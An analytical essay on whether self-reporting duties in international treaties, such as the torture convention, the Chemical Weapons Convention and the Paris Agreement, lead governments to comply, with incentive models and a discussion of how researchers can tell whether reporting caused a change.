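# Do self-reporting regimes in international treaties produce compliance?

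## What a self-reporting regime is and what would count as success

A self-reporting regime is a treaty arrangement in which each party is the main source of information about its own conduct. A government that has promised to end torture or destroy its nerve gas sends an international body a report on what it has done. The body reads the report, asks questions and usually produces an assessment. Diplomats and scholars have argued for decades over whether reporting changes what governments do or only what they write. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, where states and companies make disclosure commitments, which are promises to publish or submit information about their AI systems and safety practices.

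Whether self-reporting produces compliance matters because treaties often have little else to rely on. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2020), a study of human rights reporting, calls self-reporting the most common form of "enforcement" (quotation marks in the original) in international law. A national regulator that asks firms to report on themselves can usually punish a firm it catches cheating, but international bodies have very little power to punish a government that files nothing.

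Many treaties don't require even self-reporting. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found monitoring provisions in just over half of them, ranging from self-reporting to monitoring by an outside body. Even in arms control, where one would expect the most suspicion, 85 of 227 agreements provide for nothing more intrusive than self-reporting, by a count that Creamer and Simmons cite.

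Governments settle for reports partly because they will not agree to stronger oversight. In the early 1980s, some negotiators of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984) wanted a supervising committee with wide powers, arguing that "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful" (Creamer and Simmons, 2019, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*). Others resisted, and the finished treaty requires every party to report but allows the committee to visit a country only with its government's agreement.

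### Reports, reviews and inspections

The body that receives a report can have it reviewed or verified. In an expert review, independent specialists examine the report. In a peer review, officials of other member states examine the government that wrote it. Both kinds of review can consist entirely of reading and asking questions. Verification means checking the report against evidence that the reporting party does not control, such as samples, satellite images or an inspector's own count of the shells in a bunker. Arms control treaties usually call the report a declaration, meaning a formal statement of what a state holds or does, which others may be entitled to check.

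Verification is meant both to catch cheats and to build confidence among the parties, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, an explanation of the chemical weapons ban by India's national authority for it. An honest government benefits from this, because without inspectors it has no good way to convince a rival that a warehouse holds no weapons.

Real regimes mix these elements. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, states declare their stocks and inspectors then examine them on site. The World Trade Organization combines self-reporting with peer review. A government and the organisation's staff each provide information about the country's trade policy, and other governments question it in public. By contrast, a G20 agreement on fossil fuel subsidies depends almost exclusively on what the participating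 states report, according to Creamer and Simmons.

Regimes also differ in who can make claims about a state's performance. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, points out that some institutions let private actors do so, while others reserve that power for member states or a central body. Human rights committees accept shadow reports, which non-governmental groups file alongside the official report. This blurs the line between review and verification, because a shadow report is evidence the government does not control. But the committee has no right to enter a police station, for example, to find out which account is true.

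### Three meanings of success

Ruritania, an imaginary state, joins the torture convention. Article 19 gives it one year to report on the measures it has taken. The foreign ministry files the report in the eleventh month and answers every heading in the guidelines, but the police continue to beat suspects. Four years later, Ruritania files its second report, also on time, and faces an uncomfortable session before the committee in Geneva. The year after that, parliament makes torture a crime.

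Reporting compliance means filing the required report, complete and on time. Ruritania's is perfect throughout, but a ministry with competent staff can achieve that regardless of how the country treats its prisoners.

Substantive compliance means doing what the treaty requires beyond reporting, and Ruritania's record on this is bad for years and then mixed. The torture convention contains many separate duties. Article 4 requires states to make torture a criminal offence, which Ruritania does when its new law takes effect. Article 2 requires effective measures to prevent torture, and Article 12 requires a prompt and impartial investigation wherever there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. If the beatings continue and nobody investigates them, Ruritania now complies with Article 4 but still breaches Articles 2 and 12. A claim that a country "complies with the treaty" is therefore hard to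 assess without knowing which article is meant.

Effectiveness is distinct from compliance. A treaty is effective if it reduces the problem it addresses. If the Ruritanian law came from a new government that had campaigned on police reform and had never heard of the committee, torture might fall sharply, but not because of the treaty. If pressure from the committee instead helped cut cases from a thousand a year to three hundred, the treaty would have been effective even though Ruritania was still in breach. A government can also comply fully without the treaty having any effect, for example by promising to keep its emissions below a level it never expected to reach.

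Reports and their dates are easy to count, so people who run reporting regimes are tempted to measure success that way. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge this danger, which the literature calls "regulatory ritualism": officials follow the procedure by rote and lose sight of the outcome. Counting the abuses that governments report can also mislead, because a frank government looks worse than an evasive one. The number of abuses a government admits could easily rise in a year when the number it commits is falling.

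### From report to behaviour

Ruritania's report can change what happens in its police stations only if several things happen in order. The treaty must require Ruritania to report on the relevant conduct. The state must file a report, and the report must be accurate. Somebody must examine it. Somebody with influence over the government must react, and the government must then change what it does.

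The reporting duty may cover the wrong thing. Article 19 requires states to report on "the measures they have taken", and after the first report, only on new measures. A state can largely meet that requirement by listing statutes and training courses, without saying how many detainees were hurt. The committee can ask for more in its guidelines and questions, but the treaty text gives an evasive ministry grounds for omitting such figures.

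The most visible failures are late and missing reports. According to *The State Reporting System*, an older guide for people who bring complaints to the UN human rights committees, many states were far behind and a significant number had never sent a first report. Some committees responded by letting a government clear its whole backlog with a single document, and some began to examine countries that had sent no report.

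A report can be inaccurate without anyone lying. Ruritania's foreign ministry may not know what happens in provincial cells because nobody collects the figures. Or it may have the figures and leave them out, a temptation that depends on the consequences of disclosure. Outsiders often cannot tell ignorance from concealment. Creamer and Simmons read thousands of pages of state reports and recorded which contained statistics, but they say they had no way of knowing whether the statistics were right.

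At least one large reporting system failed to examine properly the reports it received. In 1956 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked all members to report every three years on how they were carrying out the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to Creamer and Simmons, 41 states (exactly half) responded in the first round and 67 (over 80 percent) in the second. This was good reporting compliance for a non-binding request. But the Human Rights Commission gave the reports only a perfunctory review, and after 1965 they went to a sub-commission that generally did not read them. John Humphrey, who later reviewed the episode for the International Law Association, called this "a political victory won by governments" that did not want international enforcement.

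People can react to a committee's findings only if the committee publishes them. Through the 1980s, a bloc of committee members coordinated by the Soviet Union stopped the human rights committees from judging individual countries, so a Ruritanian journalist would have found no conclusion to quote. Since the 1990s, the committees have published their findings on each country. A published finding still does little if the press is not free to print it, or if the people whose support the government needs don't care about prisoners.

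The resulting change can also be superficial. For example, parliament may pass a law against torture that prosecutors never use, or the police may switch to methods that leave no marks.

A long sequence can often fail even when each step usually succeeds. If each of the six steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about one time in four (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). The steps are surely not independent, however. A government willing to report honestly is probably also more willing than most to reform, which improves its odds of completing the sequence and makes it harder to tell how much the reporting contributed.

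Creamer and Simmons propose four routes by which reporting could improve behaviour. The first two, elite socialization and learning and capacity building, can begin well before any public reaction. Elite socialization happens when the officials who prepare and defend reports gradually adopt the norms of the experts who question them, partly because they are persuaded and partly because they want to be accepted. Learning and capacity building happens when officials find out what has worked in other countries and build up the statistics and offices they need to apply it. Domestic mobilization happens when campaigners, journalists and opposition politicians use the reports and the committee's findings to press the government. Law development happens when national and regional courts draw on the committees' interpretations in their own judgments. Creamer and Simmons offer evidence that the conditions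 for each route exist, but say they have not tested whether each one causes improvement.

Other states and markets can also apply pressure. A government that learns from a declaration, or from a gap in one, that its neighbour is keeping chemical weapons has an obvious reason to act and several ways to do so. Torture gives foreign governments a weaker motive, because torture in another country's prisons does not threaten them, and they can hardly retaliate by mistreating their own citizens. Lenders, investors and customers can avoid a country or firm with a bad record, but they need information they can use. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 United States law, made companies disclose whether their minerals came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. In the early filings, companies typically said they could not determine who controlled the mines, so investors had nothing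 to act on.

Anyone drafting a regime has to decide which of these routes it is meant to use, because mobilization requires publication, while learning can happen confidentially. Learning does depend on who attends, and a police chief or a justice ministry official will bring more of what they learn in Geneva back home than a diplomat who is posted there permanently.

### Four regimes compared

The four regimes in the table have procedures that differ at almost every step. The climate regime is the Paris Agreement of 2015. Many peer reviews by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, are not based on a treaty, so the table uses its Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which obliges members to make bribing foreign officials a crime.

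| Regime | What the state files | How often | Who examines it | May anyone inspect? | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture | A report on measures taken to carry out the treaty | Within one year of joining, then every four years | A committee of ten independent experts | Only by agreement, during a confidential inquiry into systematic torture | Comments and recommendations, to which the state may reply |
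| Paris Agreement | An emissions inventory and an account of progress towards the state's own target | Every two years, with discretion for the poorest countries and small islands | A team of technical experts, followed by questions from other governments | No right of inspection; some reviews include a visit that the government hosts | Recommendations and help from a committee with no power to punish |
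| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations of weapons, production plants and certain industrial chemicals | Within 30 days of joining, then yearly | The OPCW's staff and its Executive Council | Yes: routine inspection of declared sites, and challenge inspection at another party's request | A demand to put things right, then possible loss of treaty rights or referral to the UN |
| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention | Answers to questionnaires, with laws and case records | Once in each round of evaluation, with follow-up reports between rounds | Officials from two other members, then the full working group | Examiners visit and interview, with no power to search | A published report, repeat reviews and sometimes a public warning |

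Several of these entries come from outside the treaty text. The Paris Agreement requires parties only to report "regularly", and the two-year interval comes from their later decisions. The Anti-Bribery Convention requires members to cooperate in "a programme of systematic follow-up" and leaves the questionnaires, visits and rounds to its working group. Someone who read only the treaties would underestimate both regimes. They could overestimate the torture convention's regime, because a state may opt out of the inquiry procedure when it joins. A separate protocol of 2002 creates a body with the right to visit places of detention, but the protocol binds only the states that have ratified it.

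The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of the four that gives international inspectors a treaty right of access. It also has the heaviest consequences, though none follows automatically from an inspector's report. The other members must decide whether to suspend a member's rights, and if a case reaches the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto action.

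## When a government gains by reporting truthfully

Heavier penalties can make a government less likely to report truthfully. If the consequences of admitting a violation are as bad as those of getting caught, a government has little reason to report it. Its choice depends on how much worse the consequences of getting caught are and on the detection probability, the chance that somebody discovers a concealed violation. Economists have worked out this relationship for domestic law, where the right incentives are easier to create than in a treaty.

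### Confession in domestic law

An American company that releases a hazardous substance must report it, and failing to do so can bring fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled when such an offender will confess. An offender who confesses always pays a penalty, r. One who stays silent is inspected with probability p and, if inspected, pays a larger penalty, s. Confessing is worthwhile if r is no greater than p × s.

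Suppose the fine for a concealed spill is $1,000 and the agency inspects one polluter in ten. A polluter who says nothing pays $100 on average, so an agency that wants polluters to confess can charge them at most $100 for doing so, or slightly more if they are risk-averse. This is a 90 percent discount, and a polluter offered only 30 percent would do better to say nothing. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small.

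The lower fine for confessing neither encourages nor prevents spills, because polluters expect to lose $100 either way. The deterrent is still the chance of inspection multiplied by the fine for an unreported spill. The agency gains because it no longer has to inspect people who confess, and it could spend the savings on inspecting everyone else more often. If it doesn't, every offender reports but the number of offences stays the same.

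In a version of the model with offences of varying severity, people who report no offence should face the highest chance of inspection. The OPCW's routine inspections do the opposite, since they go to sites that a state has declared. This is reasonable because someone has to watch declared weapons until the state destroys them, but these inspections pose little risk to a government that hides weapons elsewhere.

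Treaty bodies usually lack most of the agency's powers. Few can inspect a government without its consent, and few can impose a large fine on one that conceals violations. They also can't promise leniency, because much of the harm from an admission comes from newspapers, opposition parties and rival states, which treaty bodies don't control. Under a human rights treaty, p and s may both be small while r, the embarrassment of confessing, is fairly large.

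### A threshold for honest reporting

Suppose Ruritania has joined a treaty banning chemical weapons but still has an old stock of nerve gas it has no use for. To use invented numbers, it loses 20 from embarrassment and disposal costs if it reports the stock, and 70 if it hides the stock and gets caught. If the probability of getting caught is p, Ruritania loses 70p on average by hiding the stock, so it reports only if p is greater than 20/70, or about 0.29.

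If other states offer aid worth 15 to help destroy whatever Ruritania declares, Ruritania loses only 5 by admitting what it has. Truthful reporting is then the better choice even if p is 0.1, because Ruritania would lose 7 on average by concealing. But the aid has to depend on the admission. If Ruritania could collect and keep the money by filing any report at all, a false report would also earn 15, and the threshold for p would stay at 0.29.

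Governments often conceal things because they want to keep them. If the weapons are worth 30 to Ruritania while they stay hidden, and there is no aid, concealment brings a gain of 30 with probability 1 − p and a loss of 70 with probability p, for an average of 30 − 100p. Admission still brings a loss of 20, so the two are equal when p is 0.5. Ruritania will stay silent unless discovery is more likely than not.

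| Ruritania's situation | Result of admitting | Average result of concealing | Reporting pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless stock, no aid | −20 | −70p | 0.29 |
| Useless stock, aid of 15 | −5 | −70p | 0.07 |
| Stock worth 30 while hidden, no aid | −20 | 30 − 100p | 0.50 |
| Stock worth 30 while hidden, aid of 15 | −5 | 30 − 100p | 0.35 |

Aid alone may therefore be enough to get a truthful report from a government that would be glad to get rid of the problem, but a government that values what it is hiding must also fear discovery. Drafters can raise the probability of detection, p, for instance by combining several sources of detection, or they can raise the penalty for concealment. If that penalty were 170 instead of 70, the value of p needed for truthful reporting of the valuable stock without aid would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. If the penalty for admitted violations were also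 170, no value of p below 1 would be enough.

If the penalty for an admitted violation is light, a state may break the treaty first and confess later. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this by setting the penalty for a confessed violation, r, exactly equal to the expected penalty for an unconfessed one, p × s, so confessing never lowers the expected penalty. Treaty drafters can't set penalties that precisely, but they can reserve lenient terms for what a state declares when it joins.

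The model leaves out a good deal. The p that matters is the government's own estimate, which may be wrong, and some governments will conceal weapons even when the odds are against them, as Syria did when it left part of its chemical weapons programme out of its declaration. A government is also not a single actor. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, cite a list of the groups normally involved in American arms control negotiations, which includes the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA, and they add that these bodies are themselves divided. In Ruritania, the foreign ministry might bear the embarrassment of an admission, while the army has the use of the weapons and may not tell the ministry that they exist.

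Central governments don't know about some violations. Kaplow and Shavell give the domestic example of a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Reducing the penalty for those who confess cannot lead someone to report a violation they don't know about, although a penalty may give them a reason to look for one.

### Unable or unwilling

The threshold matters most if governments break treaties deliberately. Chayes and Chayes, two American lawyers who had both served in government, argued that they seldom do. They adopted a general tendency to comply as a working assumption, since they doubted that anyone could measure it. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to decide how many respected borders offset an invasion. They gave three reasons for the assumption. Officials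 follow established rules by default because they don't have time to weigh the pros and cons again. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, and they generally feel obliged to obey the law.

On this view, most breaches have causes other than bad faith. A rule may be unclear. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of a country, and lawyers could argue about whether 400 kilometres from the border qualified. A state may also lack the means to comply. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to change the behaviour of power station operators and drivers, which requires laws, inspectors and money. Large changes also take years, so a state that is moving towards compliance can appear to be cheating if it is judged at a single point in time.

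Chayes and Chayes applied the same reasoning to missing reports. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years later, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. The protocol could not work without the figures, so its members and staff worked hard to get them, with some success. In treaties where reports mattered less to the agreement, other governments tended to treat a missing report as a technicality.

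The remedies that follow are clearer rules, practical help and persistent questioning. Questioning deals with excuses one at a time, until a government that is cheating has none left. For example, the Soviet Union maintained for years that its large radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, was for tracking objects in space. It eventually acknowledged the breach and agreed to remove the radar. In a 1995 book quoted in *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002), Chayes and Chayes described the authority to impose sanctions as "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted" and likely to be ineffective anyway.

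Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called this the managerial school and accused it of misreading its evidence. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they promised things they found easy.

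Downs and his colleagues define a treaty's depth as how much it changes states' behaviour compared with what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the greater the punishment needed to deter it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and can punish cheating only by abandoning the agreement. To sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, they must threaten to abandon it for two periods. Even a threat to abandon it permanently will sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

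Downs and colleagues thought that many celebrated agreements were shallow. SALT II, an American-Soviet arms control treaty of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues also found violations that incapacity and vague wording cannot explain. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent larger than announced, although navies know how much their ships weigh.

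The two schools also disagree about what transparency can do by itself. Managerialists think that likely discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because a state that expects exposure can't expect to enjoy the benefits for long. Downs and colleagues reply that discovery matters almost entirely because of the reaction it provokes. The Ruritanian example partly supports both views. If getting caught means losing the weapons and nothing more, concealment is worth 30(1 − p). This value shrinks as p rises, so likely discovery makes cheating less attractive. But the value never falls below zero, so Ruritania would never volunteer an admission that leaves it 20 worse off.

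Chayes and Chayes had already partly answered the charge of shallowness by arguing that a weak treaty is often the first stage of a stronger one. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a convention that did not require governments to cut anything. Two years later, governments agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000. According to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org, the world has phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

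This is a good reason not to dismiss weak first agreements, but it doesn't show that deep commitments can last without enforcement. Downs and colleagues themselves think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. If substitutes became cheap enough, the later cuts may have required less sacrifice than it seems.

The American-Soviet treaties on intermediate-range missiles (1987) and strategic weapons (1991) are hard for the enforcement school to explain, because they required real cuts but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept the missiles was disappearing. That argument is more convincing for 1991 than for 1987. It also exposes a weakness in their theory, since nobody can observe what a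 state would have done without a treaty, and a critic can always guess that it would have done much the same. They could better defend the theory by arguing that enforcement need not be written into a treaty. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits them with showing that an expectation of punishment helped sustain some American-Soviet agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

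Many well-known successes fit both accounts. From 1954, an international treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but captains widely ignored it because hardly anyone could check. In 1978, governments required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water, and compliance was nearly perfect. Chayes and Chayes stress that port authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that those authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day. The new rule made violations easier to detect and also raised the penalty, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

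A more useful test would compare states of similar competence that a treaty requires to make changes of different sizes. If incapacity and confusion explain most breaches, the size of the change should matter little after accounting for how hard it is to administer. Compliance should fall as the required sacrifice grows, even among well-run states, if incentives are the main explanation.

Tallberg found evidence that European Union countries broke rules both because compliance was expensive and because their administrations were weak. When the EU modelled its air pollution rules on Germany's, Germany had no trouble complying, while Spain faced high costs and refused to put the rules into effect. This comparison alone is weak evidence that cost was the reason, because Spain may also have had a weaker administration. The stronger evidence is that countries with good environmental records, such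 as Germany, were just as prone to break rules that required them to make large changes. Staffing problems matched the pattern of violations only loosely. In the 1980s, researchers found such problems in Britain and Ireland but rarely in France, yet France faced more legal proceedings for breaking EU rules than either.

Other breaches clearly happened because states lacked capacity. Finland faced 290 proceedings in 1996, largely because the Åland Islands, which make some of their own laws, were slow to adopt EU rules. After Finland found a way to deal with this, the number fell to 44 by 1999. Tallberg concludes that help and coercion work best together, and Jongen (2021), in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, notes that several other scholars also see the two as complementary. However, few treaties have anything to match the EU's permanent prosecutor and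 court, so the EU's experience is better evidence about why states break rules than about whether a weaker body could stop them.

Jongen also describes a third, constructivist view, in which states comply because they believe a rule is legitimate, and elite socialization can spread that belief. In the model, this would change the payoffs. Ruritania's generals might come to value the nerve gas at much less than 30, and a much lower detection probability would then be enough.

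People who run a reporting regime can get some evidence of why reports are missing by offering governments help. If the reports then arrive, as many did under the Montreal Protocol, incapacity was probably the main problem. Gaps that follow a pattern suggest a cause other than incapacity. For example, a government that publishes detailed prison statistics every year but no figure for deaths in custody probably has enough statisticians to produce one.

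## How to tell whether reporting caused a change

If states that file reports treat prisoners better than states that don't, reporting may not be the cause. A government with competent officials will find it easier both to write a report and to reform its police. The resulting correlation is a selection effect, meaning that it arises because the states that report were already different from the others.

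### A correlation without a cause

Suppose a treaty has 100 members, half with capable administrations and half with weak ones. Over ten years, every capable state improves its score for the treatment of prisoners by 2 points, and no weak state improves. Reporting has no effect on any state's score, but most of the capable states report and most of the weak ones don't.

| | Capable states (each improves by 2) | Weak states (none improves) | Average improvement |
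|---|---|---|---|
| States that report | 40 | 10 | 1.6 |
| States that do not report | 10 | 40 | 0.4 |

An analyst who simply compared the averages would credit reporting with 1.2 points that it did nothing to produce.

One remedy is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to states whose choice to report or not was unusual for their type. A capable state had an 80 percent chance of reporting, so each capable state that reports counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 states. A weak state had a 20 percent chance, so each weak state that reports counts as 5 states. After weighting, the reporters represent 50 capable and 50 weak states, and their average improvement is 1.0. The same procedure gives the non-reporters an average of 1.0, so the false effect disappears. If reporting had added half a point to every state that did it, the simple comparison would have shown a gap of 1.7, and the weighted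 comparison would have shown the correct gap of 0.5.

Weighting works here because the analyst knows which states are capable, but real studies rely on stand-ins for capability, such as income per head. Suppose the stand-in misclassifies one state in five at random. Weighting then gives reporters an average of about 1.44 and non-reporters about 0.56, so nearly three-quarters of the false effect remains. Weighting also cannot correct for a cause unrelated to anything in the data, such as a new minister's determination to reform. Creamer and Simmons, who use weighting in their study of the torture convention, acknowledge that it does not completely solve the problem of factors they cannot observe.

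Analysts can at least work out how large a hidden difference between reporting and non-reporting states would have to be to undermine a result. They assume that reporting states had some unmeasured advantage, recalculate the effect of reporting, and repeat this with larger advantages until they can no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Readers can then judge whether an advantage that large is plausible.

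Weighting is also unreliable when almost no states of a certain type report. If only one weak state in the example had reported, it would have counted as 50 states, and half of the reporters' average would have depended on events in one country.

Repeated reporting complicates the analysis because one report can influence the next. Suppose a review leads Ruritania to appoint a prisons ombudsman, who reduces beatings and also makes the next report more likely. An analyst who compares Ruritania only with other countries that have an ombudsman will miss part of the first review's effect. An analyst who ignores the ombudsman will credit the second review with the ombudsman's work. Weighting can avoid both mistakes because the analyst uses the ombudsman only to estimate how likely Ruritania was to report in each round. The analyst then multiplies these probabilities across rounds. A state that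 had an even chance of reporting in each of three rounds, and reported every time, had a one-in-eight chance of that record, so it counts as eight states.

### Who joins the treaty

States choose whether to join a treaty before they choose whether to report under it, and how they expect to behave may affect whether they join. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, found that 81 percent of the states that ratified the torture convention violated it in the same year, as did 78 percent of the democracies. They counted a state as violating the convention if there was at least one reported case of torture by the state. These governments can hardly have joined because they were already complying.

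Powell and Staton explain this with a model in which a government decides at the same time whether to join the treaty and whether to torture. Staying out brings it some international embarrassment. If it joins and tortures, it suffers consequences only if the victim goes to court and the court is willing and able to act. Victims sue only when that is likely enough to justify the expense. If suing costs a victim 10 and winning would recover 50, she will sue only if she thinks the chance of an effective court is above 20 percent. A government with weak courts can therefore join, avoid the embarrassment and keep torturing. A government with strong courts risks being held to the treaty, so if it feels threatened enough to want to use torture, it may prefer to stay out.

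They tested this on data from 1987 to 2000, using five measures of how effective a country's courts were. One was the share of a country's money that people held in forms other than cash, on the theory that people trust banks more where courts enforce contracts. By this measure, the predicted probability that a state had both fully ratified the convention and tortured systematically (at least 50 reported cases in a year) was 0.63 with weak courts and 0.44 with strong ones. The evidence that strong courts keep states that torture from joining the convention was much weaker, with a statistically significant effect in only one of ten comparisons.

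Selection can mislead in either direction. A treaty looks more effective than it is when governments join because they already comply, and less effective when they join because nobody will hold them to it. Reporting could have the same problem. A government whose newspapers and courts would use a frank report has more reason to delay it than a government that has imprisoned its critics. If many governments delay for this reason, a simple comparison of those that report with those that don't will understate the benefits of reporting.

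An earlier dispute concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which members promise not to restrict currency payments for ordinary trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted this obligation tended to keep to it. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that a researcher must account for every reason governments sign, including those that nobody can observe directly. After attempting this, von Stein concluded that the legal commitment itself had little effect and that the treaty mostly screened states by attracting those that would have complied anyway.

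Analysts can look for unobserved reasons by using a statistical model to estimate together which states sign and which comply. If states that signed despite seeming unlikely to do so also comply unusually well, analysts infer that something missing from the data caused both. This inference depends on assumptions about how the missing causes are distributed, which are hard to check against the data. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, criticised von Stein's method partly for this reason. They also argued that selection bias explained little of the difference between the two sets of results, and that a treaty can both screen and constrain states.

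Their last point is right, and it means that evidence of selection doesn't prove a treaty is useless. Screening can be valuable because it helps governments learn which partners are reliable. But someone who wants to add a reporting duty to an existing treaty needs to know whether it would change how the treaty's current members behave. Comparing members with non-members can't show this, because it mixes the effects of reporting with those of joining. Comparing members that report with members that don't is more useful, although selection is still a problem.

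### When openness looks like abuse

Suppose the Ruritanian police beat 1,000 suspects a year and outsiders hear about 100 of them. The government then starts reporting and lets campaigners into the cells. Beatings fall to 600, but outsiders now hear about 300. Recorded abuse has tripled even though actual abuse has fallen by 40 percent. This information effect can make a successful reporting regime look harmful.

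Changes in how abuse is recorded can be mistaken for changes in abuse itself. This is a serious problem for research on human rights, because most comparisons between countries use scores that academics assign after reading annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that both organisations have applied an increasingly strict "standard of accountability", looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse. The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala, for example, had 329 words in its report for 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. One widely used set of scores, known as CIRI, rated torture there as frequent in 1981, less frequent in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. The rating may have worsened after 1991 because torture increased, or only because the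 State Department knew more about it.

Fariss tried to separate a country's conduct from how strictly it is rated by treating its true respect for rights as a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which influences many things people record. In the model, the chance that a country gets the worst rating on a given scale is F(α − βθ). Here θ is the country's true respect for rights that year, β is how closely the scale tracks it, α is the boundary of the worst rating, and F is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If θ is 0 and β is 1, raising α from −1 to 1 increases the chance of the worst rating from 27 to 73 percent with no change in the country's conduct.

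Earlier models kept the boundaries, α, fixed over time. Fariss let them change from year to year for eight sets of scores based on the annual reports, but kept them fixed for five records of extreme events, such as genocides and political executions. Researchers revise these records when new evidence appears, so they serve as a baseline. Estimated average respect for rights improves steadily after a low point in the 1970s in this model, but hardly changes over the decades if all the boundaries are fixed. Fariss's model also fits the data better, even after a penalty for its greater complexity.

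The apparent effect of the torture convention depends on the choice of model. When Fariss used the scores with fixed boundaries, ratification was associated with worse treatment of people. With the new scores, it was associated with better treatment, although this result was significant only at the 10 percent level. The older result is misleading if monitors became stricter as more states ratified, because the effect of stricter monitoring on the scores is then mistaken for an effect of ratification. Fariss says the models were not designed to establish causes, and that the new result could mean that the treaty helps, that better governments ratify it, or both.

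In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), Cingranelli, who co-created the CIRI scores, and Filippov disputed the improving trend. They replaced all the data on lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, reran the model and got the same improvement. When they changed the model so that every type of violation could have a similar influence on the result, the improvement disappeared. Fariss replied in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019) that they had misunderstood the changing standard, which concerns how monitors write reports, not how academics score them. Fariss also reported that simulations supported the original conclusion.

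The test with random numbers shows that the improvement comes from the data on mass killing. This doesn't prove the improvement false, since Fariss chose those data as the anchor. But anyone who uses the scores to study torture relies on the assumption that mass killing and torture are closely connected. That assumption could be wrong, because genocide could become rarer without any decrease in violence at police stations.

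A worldwide trend matters less to a study that compares countries within the same year, because the trend affects all of them. But Fariss's correction moves the boundaries by the same amount for every country, so it can't account for the extra attention one country attracts by reporting. If Amnesty investigates Ruritania's prisons more closely because of its report, Ruritania's score may fall even after the correction. Creamer and Simmons use Fariss's scores as their main measure of outcomes, so the information effect could lead them to underestimate the benefits of reporting.

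### Comparing changes over time

Researchers can also compare each state with its own past. In a difference-in-differences study, they measure how much states changed after they began reporting and subtract the change over the same period in states that did not report. Suppose Ruritania's score rises from 3 to 6 after it starts reporting, while the score of Sylvania, which never reports, rises from 5 to 7. The estimated effect is 3 − 2, or 1 point. Sylvania's higher starting score doesn't affect this estimate, and neither does any other difference that adds a constant amount to one country's score, even if nobody has measured it.

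The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that Ruritania's score would also have risen by 2 points if it had not reported. This assumption fails in the example of the treaty with 100 members, because the capable states were improving faster for reasons other than reporting. The gap of 1.2 points in that example compares changes over time, so it is a difference-in-differences estimate and is still misleading.

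Researchers usually check whether compliance followed parallel trends in reporting and non-reporting states before reporting began. If the states that later reported were already improving faster, the estimate is suspect. But passing the check doesn't guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel without reporting. A newly elected government might dismiss the most brutal police chiefs and file an overdue report in the same year. The trends before the election would have looked parallel, and the analyst would credit the report with the effect of the dismissals.

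Comparing abuse before and after reporting starts can also mislead. A government may begin reporting after a scandal, when abuse is unusually high and likely to fall anyway. It may also improve its prisons in the year before its first review, so an analyst who uses that year as the baseline will miss much of the improvement. And if reporting makes abuse more visible, more of it is recorded just when the analyst begins looking for an effect.

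States also start reporting in different years, so a simple calculation can end up comparing late starters with early ones. If the early starters are still improving because of their reports, the calculation subtracts that improvement and underestimates the benefit of reporting. Researchers can avoid this by comparing new reporters only with states that have not yet begun.

### Evidence from individual countries

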